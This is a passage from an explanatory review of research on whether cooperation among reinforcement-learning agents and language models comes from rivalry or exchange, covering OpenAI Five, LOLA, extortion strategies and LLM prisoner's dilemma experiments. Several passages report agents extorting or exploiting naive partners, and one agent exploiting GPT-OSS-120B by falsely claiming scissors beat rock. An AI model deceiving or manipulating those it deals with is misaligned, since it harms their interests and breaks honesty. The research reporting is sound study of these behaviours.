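| Full version | 37 flags per match | 44 |
| Simpler version | 23 | 30 |

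The pairs that had trained against opponents still did far better than the game's scripted bots, which scored 14, so their teamwork did not depend on an enemy being present. But the pairs that had never faced an opponent did even better. They had the advantage of practising the exact task, and the number of flags also depends on how well each agent finds its way around. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents need a rival to learn this kind of teamwork.

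Another way is to keep the rival and change how much teammates share. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports on OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions that year. Every player on a team received the reward for winning, but most other rewards, such as those for collecting gold, went first to the player who earned them. A setting called *team spirit*, written τ, determined how much of these individual rewards the team shared. If a player earned ρ and the team's average was ρ̄, the player received

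*r* = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄.

At τ = 0 each player kept what it earned, and at τ = 1 all five received the same. Suppose a player can give up a reward of *c* so that a teammate gains *b*. The player loses (1 − τ)*c* directly and gets back a fifth of τ(*b* − *c*). Leaving aside any effect on who wins the match, helping pays when

*b*/*c* > 5/τ − 4.

At a team spirit of 0.3, helping is worthwhile for the helper only if the teammate gains more than 12.7 times what the helper gives up. At 0.8 the threshold falls to 2.25 times, and at 1 any net gain to the team is enough. Raising team spirit therefore gradually turns a social dilemma into a coordination problem.

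OpenAI wanted the agents to eventually share rewards fully, because the aim was for the whole team to win, but started training with sharing set to 0.3, where 1 is full sharing. When a teammate's good move also raises an agent's reward, the agent has more trouble working out which of its own moves helped. In small trials, teams with no sharing improved fastest at the very start, but teams set to 0.3 or 0.5 soon overtook them. The developers expected full sharing to be best later in training, but the trials ended too early to test this. In a second full-scale run, they raised the setting from 0.3 to 0.8 after about two weeks, and the agents matched the original system's skill before the planned increase to 1.

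Every team in these trials had a rival, so the trials show what happens when sharing changes while rivalry stays constant. The developers measured how well the teams played, not how often members helped one another at their own expense. A team of selfish players may improve quickly because its members learn to fight well individually, so improved play is weak evidence of cooperation.

In another small trial, OpenAI rewarded the agents only for winning or losing, so teammates shared the same reward. These agents learned much more slowly, but they still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently and to coordinate fights towards the end of the game. This fits the objection, since a common goal was enough to produce teamwork, but the trial does not show what the agents would have done with the same goal and no opponent.

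### Selection between groups without a fight

A better test of the contest account would start with a real social dilemma inside the group. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) uses two such games, each with five players. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if a reservoir gets too dirty. Cleaning the reservoir earns nothing, so each player would rather leave it to the others. In Harvest, apples regrow only where others are still nearby, so players who pick too fast destroy the supply. Each player's reward from the game is the apples it collects, minus any penalties. Penalising another player subtracts 1 from the penaliser's reward and 50 from the target's.

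The researchers gave each agent an additional internal reward, which a very small neural network calculated from how well all the players had been doing. Depending on the network, other players' success could raise or lower this reward. The agents learned to play by reinforcement learning, while the networks evolved more slowly through selection and random change.

With no internal reward, the group's total score fell to about 0 in Cleanup and reached about 400 in Harvest, which is what players get by picking apples as fast as they can. Letting each agent evolve its own internal reward, with fitness based on its own score, made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. The networks mostly evolved to be selfish, consistent with Darwin's worry about brave men.

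Cooperation rose sharply when all five players in a game used the same reward network and the researchers selected these networks by the group's total score. They still selected the rest of each agent by its individual score. These groups did as well as agents with a hand-designed dislike of inequality. In the game Cleanup, the evolved networks simply rewarded agents when other players received rewards.

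Selection between groups can therefore produce cooperation among learning agents where selection between individuals does not. But the groups never met or took anything from one another. A reward network spread because groups that used it collected more apples. The groups competed only in the broad sense that some groups' traits spread at the expense of others', and the players had no enemy to unite against.

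An arrangement without selection between groups also worked. The researchers put cooperative agents in games with other cooperative agents, but selected each agent and its internal reward by individual score. These groups did about as well as those with shared networks. As in Axelrod and Hamilton's clusters, cooperators benefited because they mostly met each other. However, sorting the agents this way had no effect if they lacked an internal reward.

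The shared-reward objection still partly applies to this experiment. The game rewarded each player separately, and nobody programmed the agents to value the others' rewards. But the researchers chose to score the reward networks by the group's total reward, and evolution then made the agents value one another's rewards. Selection thus introduced the common interest that game designers usually provide directly. Wang and colleagues add that their method is not a standard case of group selection, because the agents constantly changed groups. The agents also knew exactly how well the others were doing, which real agents often don't.

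### Language models in a team tournament

Tonini and Galke took three openly available language models, Qwen3 14b, Phi4 reasoning and Cogito 14b, and, without training them, had each play against copies of itself in six-player tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompts gave the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, and called the moves "action a" and "action b" to avoid hinting at cooperation. A match lasted several rounds, up to a limit, but either player could end it early. Every five rounds, the model planned its play, then criticised and revised the plan.

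The tournaments came in three versions:

- **Repetition only.** There were no teams. Everyone played everyone else, which made 15 matches, and each player's goal was the highest personal score.
- **Group competition only.** There were two teams of three. Players met only members of the other team, in 9 matches, and their goal was the highest team score.
- **Both.** There were two teams of three, but everyone played everyone else, in 15 matches. The goal was the highest team score and the highest personal score.

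The researchers ran each version five times per model. They recorded how often players cooperated overall and on the first move of a match, when the prompt did not identify the opponent or its team.

| Model | Moves | Repetition only | Group competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | All | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| | First | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Phi4 | All | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| | First | 29% | 29% | 43% |
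| Cogito | All | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| | First | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most when the game combined repeated interaction with group competition, while Cogito cooperated most under group competition alone. Tonini and Galke suggest that Cogito understood the game less well. After each match they asked the models about the rules, the state of play and the opponent's behaviour, and Cogito answered least accurately. That may be the reason, but with only three models it is easy to find some difference that fits. Tonini and Galke also mention another possible reason, that Cogito's developers trained it by an unusual method.

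Their hypothesis was that cooperation with both mechanisms would be higher than with either one alone. Super-additivity is a different claim, and they ran no version with neither mechanism to test it. We can therefore only work out how high the missing rate would have to be. Cooperation is super-additive if the rate with neither is higher than

repetition only + group competition only − both.

For Qwen3's results to be super-additive, the missing rate must exceed 13% over all moves and 14% on first moves. For Phi4, the threshold is 15% on first moves and −9% over all moves, so its overall result is super-additive whatever the missing rate is. For Cogito, the missing rate would have to exceed 54% over all moves and 67% on first moves. Both thresholds are higher than Cogito's rates under repetition alone, so its results could be super-additive only if repetition had made it less cooperative.

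A high value for the missing rate, the rate of cooperation with neither mechanism, could weaken the case for the theory. Language models often cooperate without any special reason to. If Qwen3 did so 30% of the time with neither mechanism, then repetition alone would have lowered its cooperation rate by 8 percentage points, group competition alone would have lowered it by 7, and the two together would have raised it by only 2. The combined effect would still be super-additive, but it would be weak evidence that the two mechanisms explain cooperation.

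### What the tournament leaves open

The averages in the table also mix different kinds of opponent. Under group competition alone, players never met a teammate. With both mechanisms, 6 of the 15 matches were between teammates. Suppose Phi4 cooperated with rivals 13% of the time in both versions. If all matches were equally long, it would reach its overall rate of 43% by cooperating with teammates 88% of the time. For Qwen3, the corresponding figure is about 46%. Much of the rise could therefore come from giving the players teammates. Tonini and Galke report more cooperation within teams than between them, with the largest gap in Phi4 and the smallest in Cogito. They attribute the higher overall rates mainly to matches between teammates.

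Players had an obvious reason to cooperate with teammates, because it raised the team's score whatever the teammate did. Cooperating with a rival lowered the player's own score and raised the rival's. So the shared-reward objection applies here too, although the players also had a personal score. A useful control would be a single team of three, told to get the highest total score with no other team to beat. If Phi4 cooperated just as much there, competition with a rival team would not have increased its cooperation.

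"Group competition only" also involved repetition, since players could meet the same rival for many rounds in a match. The first move was therefore not a one-off meeting, and a player might have cooperated on it in the hope of a good start. With both mechanisms, a player facing an unknown opponent had a two-in-five chance of facing a teammate, while under group competition alone it could work out from the rules that the opponent was a rival. This difference may partly explain the higher rate of first-move cooperation.

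The first-move figures are also less certain. Each is based on 150 moves, or 90 under group competition alone. For Qwen3, the 95% confidence intervals are 20–34% with repetition only and 31–47% with both repetition and group competition, which overlap slightly. The real uncertainty is probably larger. These intervals are about as wide as they would be if every move were independent, but players in the same tournament were copies of one model and formed their plans from matches with each other. There were also only five tournaments of each version.

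Removing a rival partway through a tournament would test one of the clearest differences between the two accounts, but none of the tournaments did this. Researchers could easily do it with language models by stating in the prompt, after several matches, that the other team had left and only personal scores now counted. Because the models' parameters did not change during the tournament, any remaining cooperation could come only from their original training or from the plans and match records in their prompts. A second test would introduce a player who belonged to neither team. The outsiders in these tournaments were all rivals, whose gains made it harder for a player's own team to win, so refusing to cooperate with them may have been good strategy rather than hostility to strangers.

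## Whether self-interested learning agents arrive at reciprocity

The players in Axelrod's tournaments began with finished strategies. A learning agent has to discover tit for tat, or something like it, by trial and error, and two agents that learn independently usually fail to. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, note that agents that treat each other as a fixed part of their surroundings typically end up defecting in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They do so even when they meet often enough for reciprocity to leave both much better off.

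### Why independent learners defect

Suppose Column cooperates with probability *p* after Row has cooperated and with probability *q* after she has defected. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Row averages 3*p* points a round in a long game if she always cooperates and 1 + 4*q* if she always defects. At the start of training Column moves more or less at random, so *p* and *q* are both about one half. Row then averages 1.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so her learning algorithm makes defection more likely. Column learns to defect for the same reason.

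Row would learn to cooperate if Column reciprocated strongly. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1, cooperating earns her 2.7 and defecting 1.4. A weak tendency to reciprocate is not enough, though. If we drew *p* and *q* at random between 0 and 1, constant cooperation would earn her more than constant defection only one time in six.

Column's algorithm gives him little reason to start reciprocating either. Reciprocity would benefit him by teaching Row to cooperate, but she learns slowly, over many games, and his algorithm credits a move only with the rewards that follow it in the same game. Within one game Row's strategy is fixed, and early in training it hardly depends on his moves, so he loses points by rewarding her cooperation and gains nothing in return.

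Once both agents always defect, neither can gain by changing alone, so they are stuck. Mutual tit for tat would be a much better equilibrium, but Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that self-interested learners find the cooperative equilibria very hard to reach.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In most real dilemmas, people cooperate or defect through a long series of actions rather than a single choice between two options. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore trained pairs of independent learners in two games of this kind.

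In Gathering, two players collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and take time to grow back. Players can also fire a beam, and anyone it hits twice is out of the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, players fired often if apples were scarce or removed players stayed out for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful and removed players returned quickly.

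In Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey, and when one of them catches it, both receive a reward if the other is close enough. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when "close enough" covered a wider area.

Leibo and colleagues then worked out what cooperative and defecting agents earned against each other, and in both games the payoffs were ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. A model that reduced each game to a single choice would therefore treat them alike. Yet they found that the same change to an experiment could promote cooperation in one game and discourage it in the other. A likely reason is that the behaviour that is harder to learn differs between the games. In Gathering it is aggression, because a player has to learn to aim the beam but can be peaceful by simply not using it. In Wolfpack it is probably hunting together. Anything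 that helps agents learn difficult behaviour could then make them more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack.

Neither result amounts to reciprocity. The wolves stood to gain a shared reward, and in Gathering the researchers measured how often players fired, not whether one held fire because the other did. The game also counts against a simple version of the contest account, since rivalry over scarce food led to more fighting and no truce, although both players would have earned more without fighting.

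### Extortion strategies

Learning agents can escape mutual defection, but in the route researchers found, they pass through an unfair kind of reciprocity. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that never earn less than their partner and often earn more, whereas tit for tat never earns more. According to *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, their result is that in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* calls this counter-intuitive because such a simple strategy constrains the other player so tightly.

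An *extortion strategy* uses this power to make cooperation the other player's best reply while the extortioner takes the larger share of the gain. The extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always χ times the partner's:

extortioner's average − P = χ(partner's average − P).

The table shows one such strategy for χ = 3 and the usual payoffs, where P is 1.

| Last round | Extortioner's gain over P | Partner's gain over P | First gain minus 3 × second | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
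|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds the fourth column, divided by 26, to 1 if the extortioner cooperated in the last round and to 0 if not. Over a long game, the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so these additions must average zero, and so must the fourth column. The extortioner therefore gains exactly three times as much as the partner, whatever the partner does.

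Against a partner who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The partner then averages about 1.91 points per round and the extortioner 3.73. If the partner always defects, both get 1. The partner therefore does best by always cooperating, but still earns well below the 3 points each player gets from mutual cooperation. When χ is 1, the two gain equally, and *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that the strategy can then be viewed as tit for tat.

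People give in to extortion as well, at least from machines. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human players faced extortionate and generous computer programs. When the games were long enough and the players knew they were facing a program, extortion earned more than generosity, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

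Two fixed extortioners do badly against each other because each one's gain must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. According to the table, neither ever cooperates after a round in which both defected, so once both defect, they defect forever.

Two extortioners that learn can end up cooperating, because each one's attempt at extortion makes cooperation profitable for the other. Every outcome except mutual defection gives the players more than 2 points in total, and an extortioner's rule divides any joint gain three to one in its own favor. If Column is an extortioner and Row starts to cooperate occasionally after mutual defection, Row still gains something, so her learning algorithm will reinforce the change. Row is also an extortioner, so Column has the same reason to cooperate.

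### Agents that try to influence what others learn

A *learning-aware agent* accounts for its partner's learning and tries to influence it. A *naive learner* ignores the effect of its play on its partner's learning. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues published an early learning-aware method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). An ordinary algorithm adjusts the agent's strategy to earn more against its partner's present strategy. LOLA first predicts the partner's next learning step, which depends partly on the agent's own play, and adjusts the agent's strategy to earn more after that step. Two LOLA agents trained together learned to play tit for tat.

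Lu and colleagues set out to remove several weaknesses of LOLA. It needs access to the partner's learning algorithm, looks only a few steps ahead, and assumes a naive partner even when the partner is another LOLA agent. Lu and colleagues instead treated each whole game as one move in a longer game, during which the partner keeps learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, the longer game covered 100 of the partner's learning steps. Their agent learned to extort naive learners without access to their learning algorithms. To get two such agents to cooperate, the researchers first trained them against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other learning-aware agents.

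Meulemans and colleagues explained why this order works. They found that a learning-aware agent learned to extort naive learners even if it started out always defecting. Two agents that had learned extortion began to cooperate once they trained against each other. The researchers then trained a mixed group of learning-aware and naive agents, with each agent facing all the others and no planned order. The learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with each other and kept extorting the naive ones.

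A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. These agents update their strategies only at the end of a long series of games, so none of them sees a partner learn during the series, and they can't find out that rewarding a partner's cooperation makes it cooperate more later. They can discover this by playing with naive learners, which consider only the current game and change their strategies during the series.

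The same reasoning explains when LOLA works. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its real partner's strategy. After a few simulated learning steps, this learner still plays much like the real partner, which is also trying to influence the agent. After many steps, the learner becomes an easy target for extortion. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated when they simulated few steps, but when they simulated many, each tried to extort the other and both earned little.

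They also tried their method on a two-player version of Cleanup, the game in which apples stop growing if nobody cleans up pollution. Players could freeze each other for a while by "zapping". Learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and less of the zapping. When paired with each other, learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped less than agents trained by earlier methods. Naive partners still earned more alongside learning-aware agents than alongside agents trained by the earlier methods.

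### Adapting within a game

Designers of these systems still had to decide which agents would be naive and which learning-aware. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed that one agent can be both. Their agents are small networks that remember the whole of the current game. They play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1.

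Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy was a set of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents had to work out from an opponent's moves which kind it was. Agents trained this way came to cooperate with each other under both learning algorithms tested.

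Partway through training, the agents were already defecting often against fixed strategies that did not resemble tit for tat, so they had not simply learned from the fixed strategies to cooperate. In this game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Against an opponent who responds only to the player's last move, cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the probability that the opponent cooperates in return by more than 0.5. Only about one random opponent in eight responds that strongly.

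Weis and colleagues separated the process into steps. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to recognise its opponent and find a good reply within a single game, without any change to its network. This skill made it vulnerable to extortion. When the researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it, because its opponent would reliably adapt. The new agent averaged about 0.9 points a round under one algorithm and 1.25 under the other. The first figure is less than the 1 point from mutual cooperation but still more than its opponent earned. When the researchers then trained two of these extortioners against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation during the game, and learning between games made the change permanent.

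The result depends on agents not knowing in advance what kind of opponent they face, and on their training against fixed strategies as well as other learners. Two further experiments, each removing one of these conditions, ended in mutual defection under both algorithms. An agent that already knows its opponent's type, or always meets the same type, has no need to adapt during the game, so its opponent has no adaptation to exploit.

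The last step is less reliable than the others. Under the more standard of the two algorithms, pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues suggest that their findings carry over to language models, which also adapt to what they read and are trained on a wide variety of material. But their own agents played only one game, with two possible moves.

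### Training language models in social dilemmas

Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning erodes the social norms that language models start with, so these norms did not keep the models from ending up like the small networks. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each against copies of itself, and in every game the models ended up playing greedily. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them cooperated to some extent at first and then drifted towards defection.

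In a game called Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, depending on private hands of rock, paper or scissors. Players exchange one message each and then say how many coins they want. If the players take turns being the one who values the coins more, and that player always gets them all, each averages 50 points a round. If both always ask for everything, they split the coins equally and average 27.5. The trained models told each other the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins.

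Piche and colleagues then adapted a learning-aware method called Advantage Alignment. An *advantage* is how much better a move turned out than expected. The method keeps the ordinary learning rule and adds a term that depends on the other player's advantages. This term reinforces moves that help the other player when the agent has recently done well, and moves that hurt the other player when it has done badly, so the agent learns to return good and bad treatment.

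With this method, Qwen models with 7 billion parameters averaged 2.96 points a round against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, close to the 3 points that steady cooperation earns. Without the extra term, they averaged 1.0. The table gives the average scores in Trust-and-Split. The unconditional cooperators are models that the researchers rewarded for the total score of both players.

| First player | Second player | First player's score | Second player's score |
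|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Unconditional cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Unconditional cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The trained models lost little to greedy players, but they also took advantage of partners who never retaliated. A new agent trained to earn as much as possible against a frozen copy of one of these models learned to cooperate. A new agent trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, instead learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock.

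The method does not always work. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with Olmo, a model from another family, broke down into malformed text under the same settings. The method also requires access to the other player's advantages during training, which a real competitor would be unlikely to share.

Varied partners were not enough in these experiments. Without the extra term, the models became greedy even though they trained partly against stored past versions of themselves. This doesn't contradict Weis and colleagues, because past versions of one model probably differ much less from each other than random strategies do.

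*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested the first half of the mechanism, extortion, on a model with only 2 billion parameters. Two naive learners playing a prisoner's dilemma ended in mutual defection, at 1.00 point each. The researchers then let one learner, the "shaper", see a running count of past outcomes and learn only after its partner had updated several times. The shaper first cooperated enough to keep its partner cooperating, then slowly cooperated less. It averaged 3.96 points and its partner 0.10, less than the partner would have got by always defecting. A true extortion strategy never pushes its partner below the mutual-defection payoff, so this shaper was exploiting how its partner learned, not only how it replied.

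The pair reached mutual cooperation only when the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its highest-scoring outcome. These experiments matched one shaper with one naive learner, so they don't show whether two language-model shapers would push each other into cooperating.

### Pressure between rivals or gains from exchange

In the experiments by Weis and colleagues, agents come to cooperate because each is trying to get the better of the other. This seems to support the contest account. The exchange account in its simplest form also has a problem, because independent learners rarely arrive at reciprocity even though they are self-interested, meet repeatedly, and would gain from it. Axelrod and Hamilton's clusters don't solve this problem, since they need a few reciprocators to start with.

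However, pressure produces cooperation only if the agents can gain from cooperating. Garcia Segura and colleagues used the same method in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The shaper won 0.99 points a round and its partner lost as much. The pressure also has to come from both sides, since in their prisoner's dilemma a shaper exploited a partner that could not push back.

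The agents are also rivals in a weaker sense than most contest theories require. Each tries to raise its own total and has no interest in lowering the other's, unlike the players in Behr's ranking of Axelrod's tournament. There are no groups and no common enemy. In the game used by Weis and colleagues, a cooperating agent would lose the partnership's benefit of 1 point a round if its partner disappeared, so their cooperation is an exchange by the test applied earlier to truces. But the learners find this exchange through rivalry, because they reach a deal only by struggling over its terms, unlike partners in a biological market.

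### Trade that nobody programmed

Agents in a prisoner's dilemma have cooperation as one of their two moves, but in other experiments they had to discover that trading was worthwhile. Johanson and colleagues built a game called Fruit Market for *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Half the players are good at producing apples but get more reward from eating bananas, and the other half are the reverse. Players move around a map, produce and eat fruit, and offer a number of apples for a number of bananas, or the other way round.

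*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) summarises the results. The agents learned to trade and bargain, lowering their demands when neighbours made competing offers. Prices followed supply and demand. On some maps, agents became merchants who bought apples where they were plentiful and sold them where they were scarce. But the game carried out each trade automatically once both sides had agreed, so neither could cheat. When agents could only drop fruit and pick it up, they learned not to give any away, and trade did not develop.

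Garbus and Pollack got agents to trade without such a mechanism. In their game, four agents gather fruits and greens from patches in the corners of a map. An agent that eats both foods in the same step gets a reward of 1, compared with 0.1 for one food alone. At night, agents lose reward except near a campfire in the middle of the map. During the day, an agent has time to gather from only one patch.

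For most of the first 55,000 rounds of training, the agents foraged by day and waited by the fire at night. Then they began to exchange food. In four of the five trials they settled into two pairs, each with one agent holding fruits and the other greens. The partners stood apart, each dropped half a unit of food, and then swapped places to pick up what the other had left.

These were ordinary independent learners, the kind that end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. They probably succeeded partly because an agent could take its food back if its partner offered nothing. When the researchers controlled one agent in each pair and tried to cheat its partner, they never got food without giving any in return. The stakes also favoured trade. Garbus and Pollack estimate that a cheated agent lost about 0.5 points of reward, while food from a partner brought about 5. By the rule *w* > *c*/*b*,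 exchange is then worthwhile if the chance of another exchange is above one in ten, compared with one in two in the standard prisoner's dilemma.

The agents also needed a reason to stay together. When the researchers reduced the night penalty, agents stayed out to gather both foods themselves and traded less. With no penalty, they sometimes dropped food they would never eat, but other agents rarely gave anything in return, even after ten days of computing. Garbus and Pollack compare the nights by the fire to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the same partners meet many times with little else to do.

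Agents in this game exchanged the two foods at close to one for one even when the patches held six units of one and four of the other, whereas prices in Fruit Market followed supply. Garbus and Pollack don't explain this. Fixed partnerships may be part of the reason, since agents that never look for other partners can't outbid one another. When the researchers kept an agent's usual partner away from the fire, some agents traded nearly as much with a new one, but many didn't trade at all.

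In the fifth trial, the food was divided differently. One agent gathered both foods for itself, two shared a fruit patch, and the fourth had a patch of greens to itself. At night, the agent with the greens dropped some for one of the fruit gatherers, then went to trade with the other. When the researchers stopped it from leaving this gift, the usual recipient got in the way of the trade and tried to take the food. Garbus and Pollack compare this to *tolerated theft*, in which an animal gives up food because defending it would be worse than losing it. The agent with the greens relied on its trading partner for fruit, but it would be better off without the other fruit gatherer, which it fed to keep it away.

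## Whether language-model agents cooperate because it pays

Language models may cooperate only because of habits they learned from human writing and post-training. Garbus and Pollack's agents started with no habits, so any trade between them had to come from the rewards of the game.

This *inherited-disposition explanation* is an alternative to both the contest account and the exchange account. It predicts that cooperation will vary with the wording of a game and the developer that trained the model, and much less with the payoffs, the chance of another round or the presence of a rival. The habit of cooperating may have originated in exchange or war among the people who wrote the training text. If so, a model's behaviour is evidence about those people, but little evidence about whether cooperation benefits the model now.

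### Models that compete alike but cooperate differently

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions, bargaining games and social dilemmas. The standard prisoner's dilemma had the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and lasted ten rounds, a length given in the prompt. Randomly chosen letters, such as J and F, stood for the two moves.

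The models all scored similarly on an index of competitiveness, between 0.28 and 0.38, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The moves had neutral names, so the word "cooperate" can't explain this spread.

But the two extremes come from different experiments. GPT-5 Nano belonged to a group of 16 mostly cheaper models that played both each other and fixed strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 played only fixed strategies, once in each combination of game and opponent. How often a reciprocating player cooperates depends heavily on its opponents. Over ten rounds, tit for tat cooperates 100% of the time with a constant cooperator and 10% of the time with a constant defector.

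A fairer comparison is how each model responded to its opponent's last move. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% and 1.0% of the time, respectively. The models therefore differ greatly, although "48-fold" is not a reliable measure of the difference.

Affonso found that the developer predicted cooperation better than a model's size or reasoning ability did. But the developer alone is a poor guide, because successive models from the same developer differed widely. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. All four models were in the group that played each other. Something about how developers train each version evidently affects cooperation,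 as the inherited-disposition explanation predicts.

The final round tests more directly whether models cooperate because it pays, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, as a self-interested player that cares about its reputation would. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10–20% typically for people. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, though they may just not take into account that no rounds follow the last one.

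Claude Opus 4.6 therefore fits neither explanation neatly. It returns good and bad treatment much as tit for tat does, but it often keeps cooperating when it has nothing left to gain. It would do both if training had given it a habit of reciprocating regardless of how many rounds remain.

### What the word "cooperate" does

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) changed the wording of the prisoner's dilemma in stages. Four openly available models each played 50 rounds against a copy of itself, under instructions to maximise its own total payoff and answer in one word. The first version named the game and called the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". A later version dropped the name and changed the payoffs from 5, 3, 1 and 0 to 11, 7, 3 and 1. The last version also renamed the moves "Circle" and "Square".

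| Model | Named game | No name, new payoffs | Circle and Square as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 100% | 72% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 89% | 47% |

The table shows how often the first player cooperated. The new payoffs leave the incentives unchanged, since reciprocity still requires at least a 50% chance of another round. Renaming the moves also leaves the incentives unchanged, but it cut cooperation by 28 to 64 percentage points. An agent that cooperates only because of the incentives should cooperate just as often whatever the moves are called.

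The wording did not always increase cooperation. Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, almost always defected when the prompt named the game, perhaps because the name led it to give the textbook answer. The Circle and Square results also varied widely between runs, and cooperation rates of 36–52% could mean the models chose almost at random. But the three larger models also cooperated much less in six other social dilemmas with neutral labels and randomly generated payoffs, where their rates ranged from 0 to 39% and Qwen2.5-72B never exceeded 1%.

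Even in the named game, the larger models did not cooperate unconditionally. They always cooperated with each other, but when one of them played Llama-3-8B, both soon defected almost every time. Asking the larger models to reason step by step also led them to defect much more often. The familiar wording therefore makes cooperation a strong default, but a defecting partner or reasoning about the payoffs can override it.

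Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked for the source of this default inside Llama-3-8B. The model processes text through a series of layers. They applied its final output step to each layer to see which move was more probable at that point. Defecting was more probable for roughly the first three-quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95% before the last layer reduced it to 39%. This late rise disappeared when the moves were called Circle and Square.

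The default was already present in the version of the model that had not gone through post-training, where the probability reached about 99% and stayed high to the end. In this model, the default seems to come from the original training text, and post-training weakened it. This is good evidence for a habit learned from human writing, although it concerns only one small model and one game.

### When a longer history reduces cooperation

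Reciprocity requires some memory, because an agent can't respond to its partner's past moves if it can't see them. More memory should do no harm, since an agent that can see eighty rounds can still play tit for tat by using only the last one.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models and four social dilemmas. Copies of a model played each other for up to 500 rounds. In the prompts, the researchers told the agents to aim for long-term reward and said there was a 99% probability that another round would follow. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

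When the agents could not see earlier rounds, they often defected, as reciprocity predicts. Showing them two past rounds raised cooperation sharply in most models, but showing them more lowered it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the OpenAI model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two visible rounds and 20.6% with 80. In a game about trusting a partner with money, the cooperation rate of Google's Gemma-3-12B fell from 51.2% to 9.5%, and its average reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19.

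The other 10 combinations stayed at 95% or more throughout. We can't tell from this whether the agents were reciprocating, because an agent that always cooperates with a copy of itself never sees a defection it could retaliate against.

The decline fits unforgiving reciprocity better than the idea that agents do whatever earns them the most, because they earned less as they cooperated less. A stray defection soon disappears from a prompt that shows only the last two rounds, but it stays for 80 rounds in a prompt that shows the last 80, as does every retaliation that follows. Permanent retaliation had the same weakness in Axelrod's first tournament.

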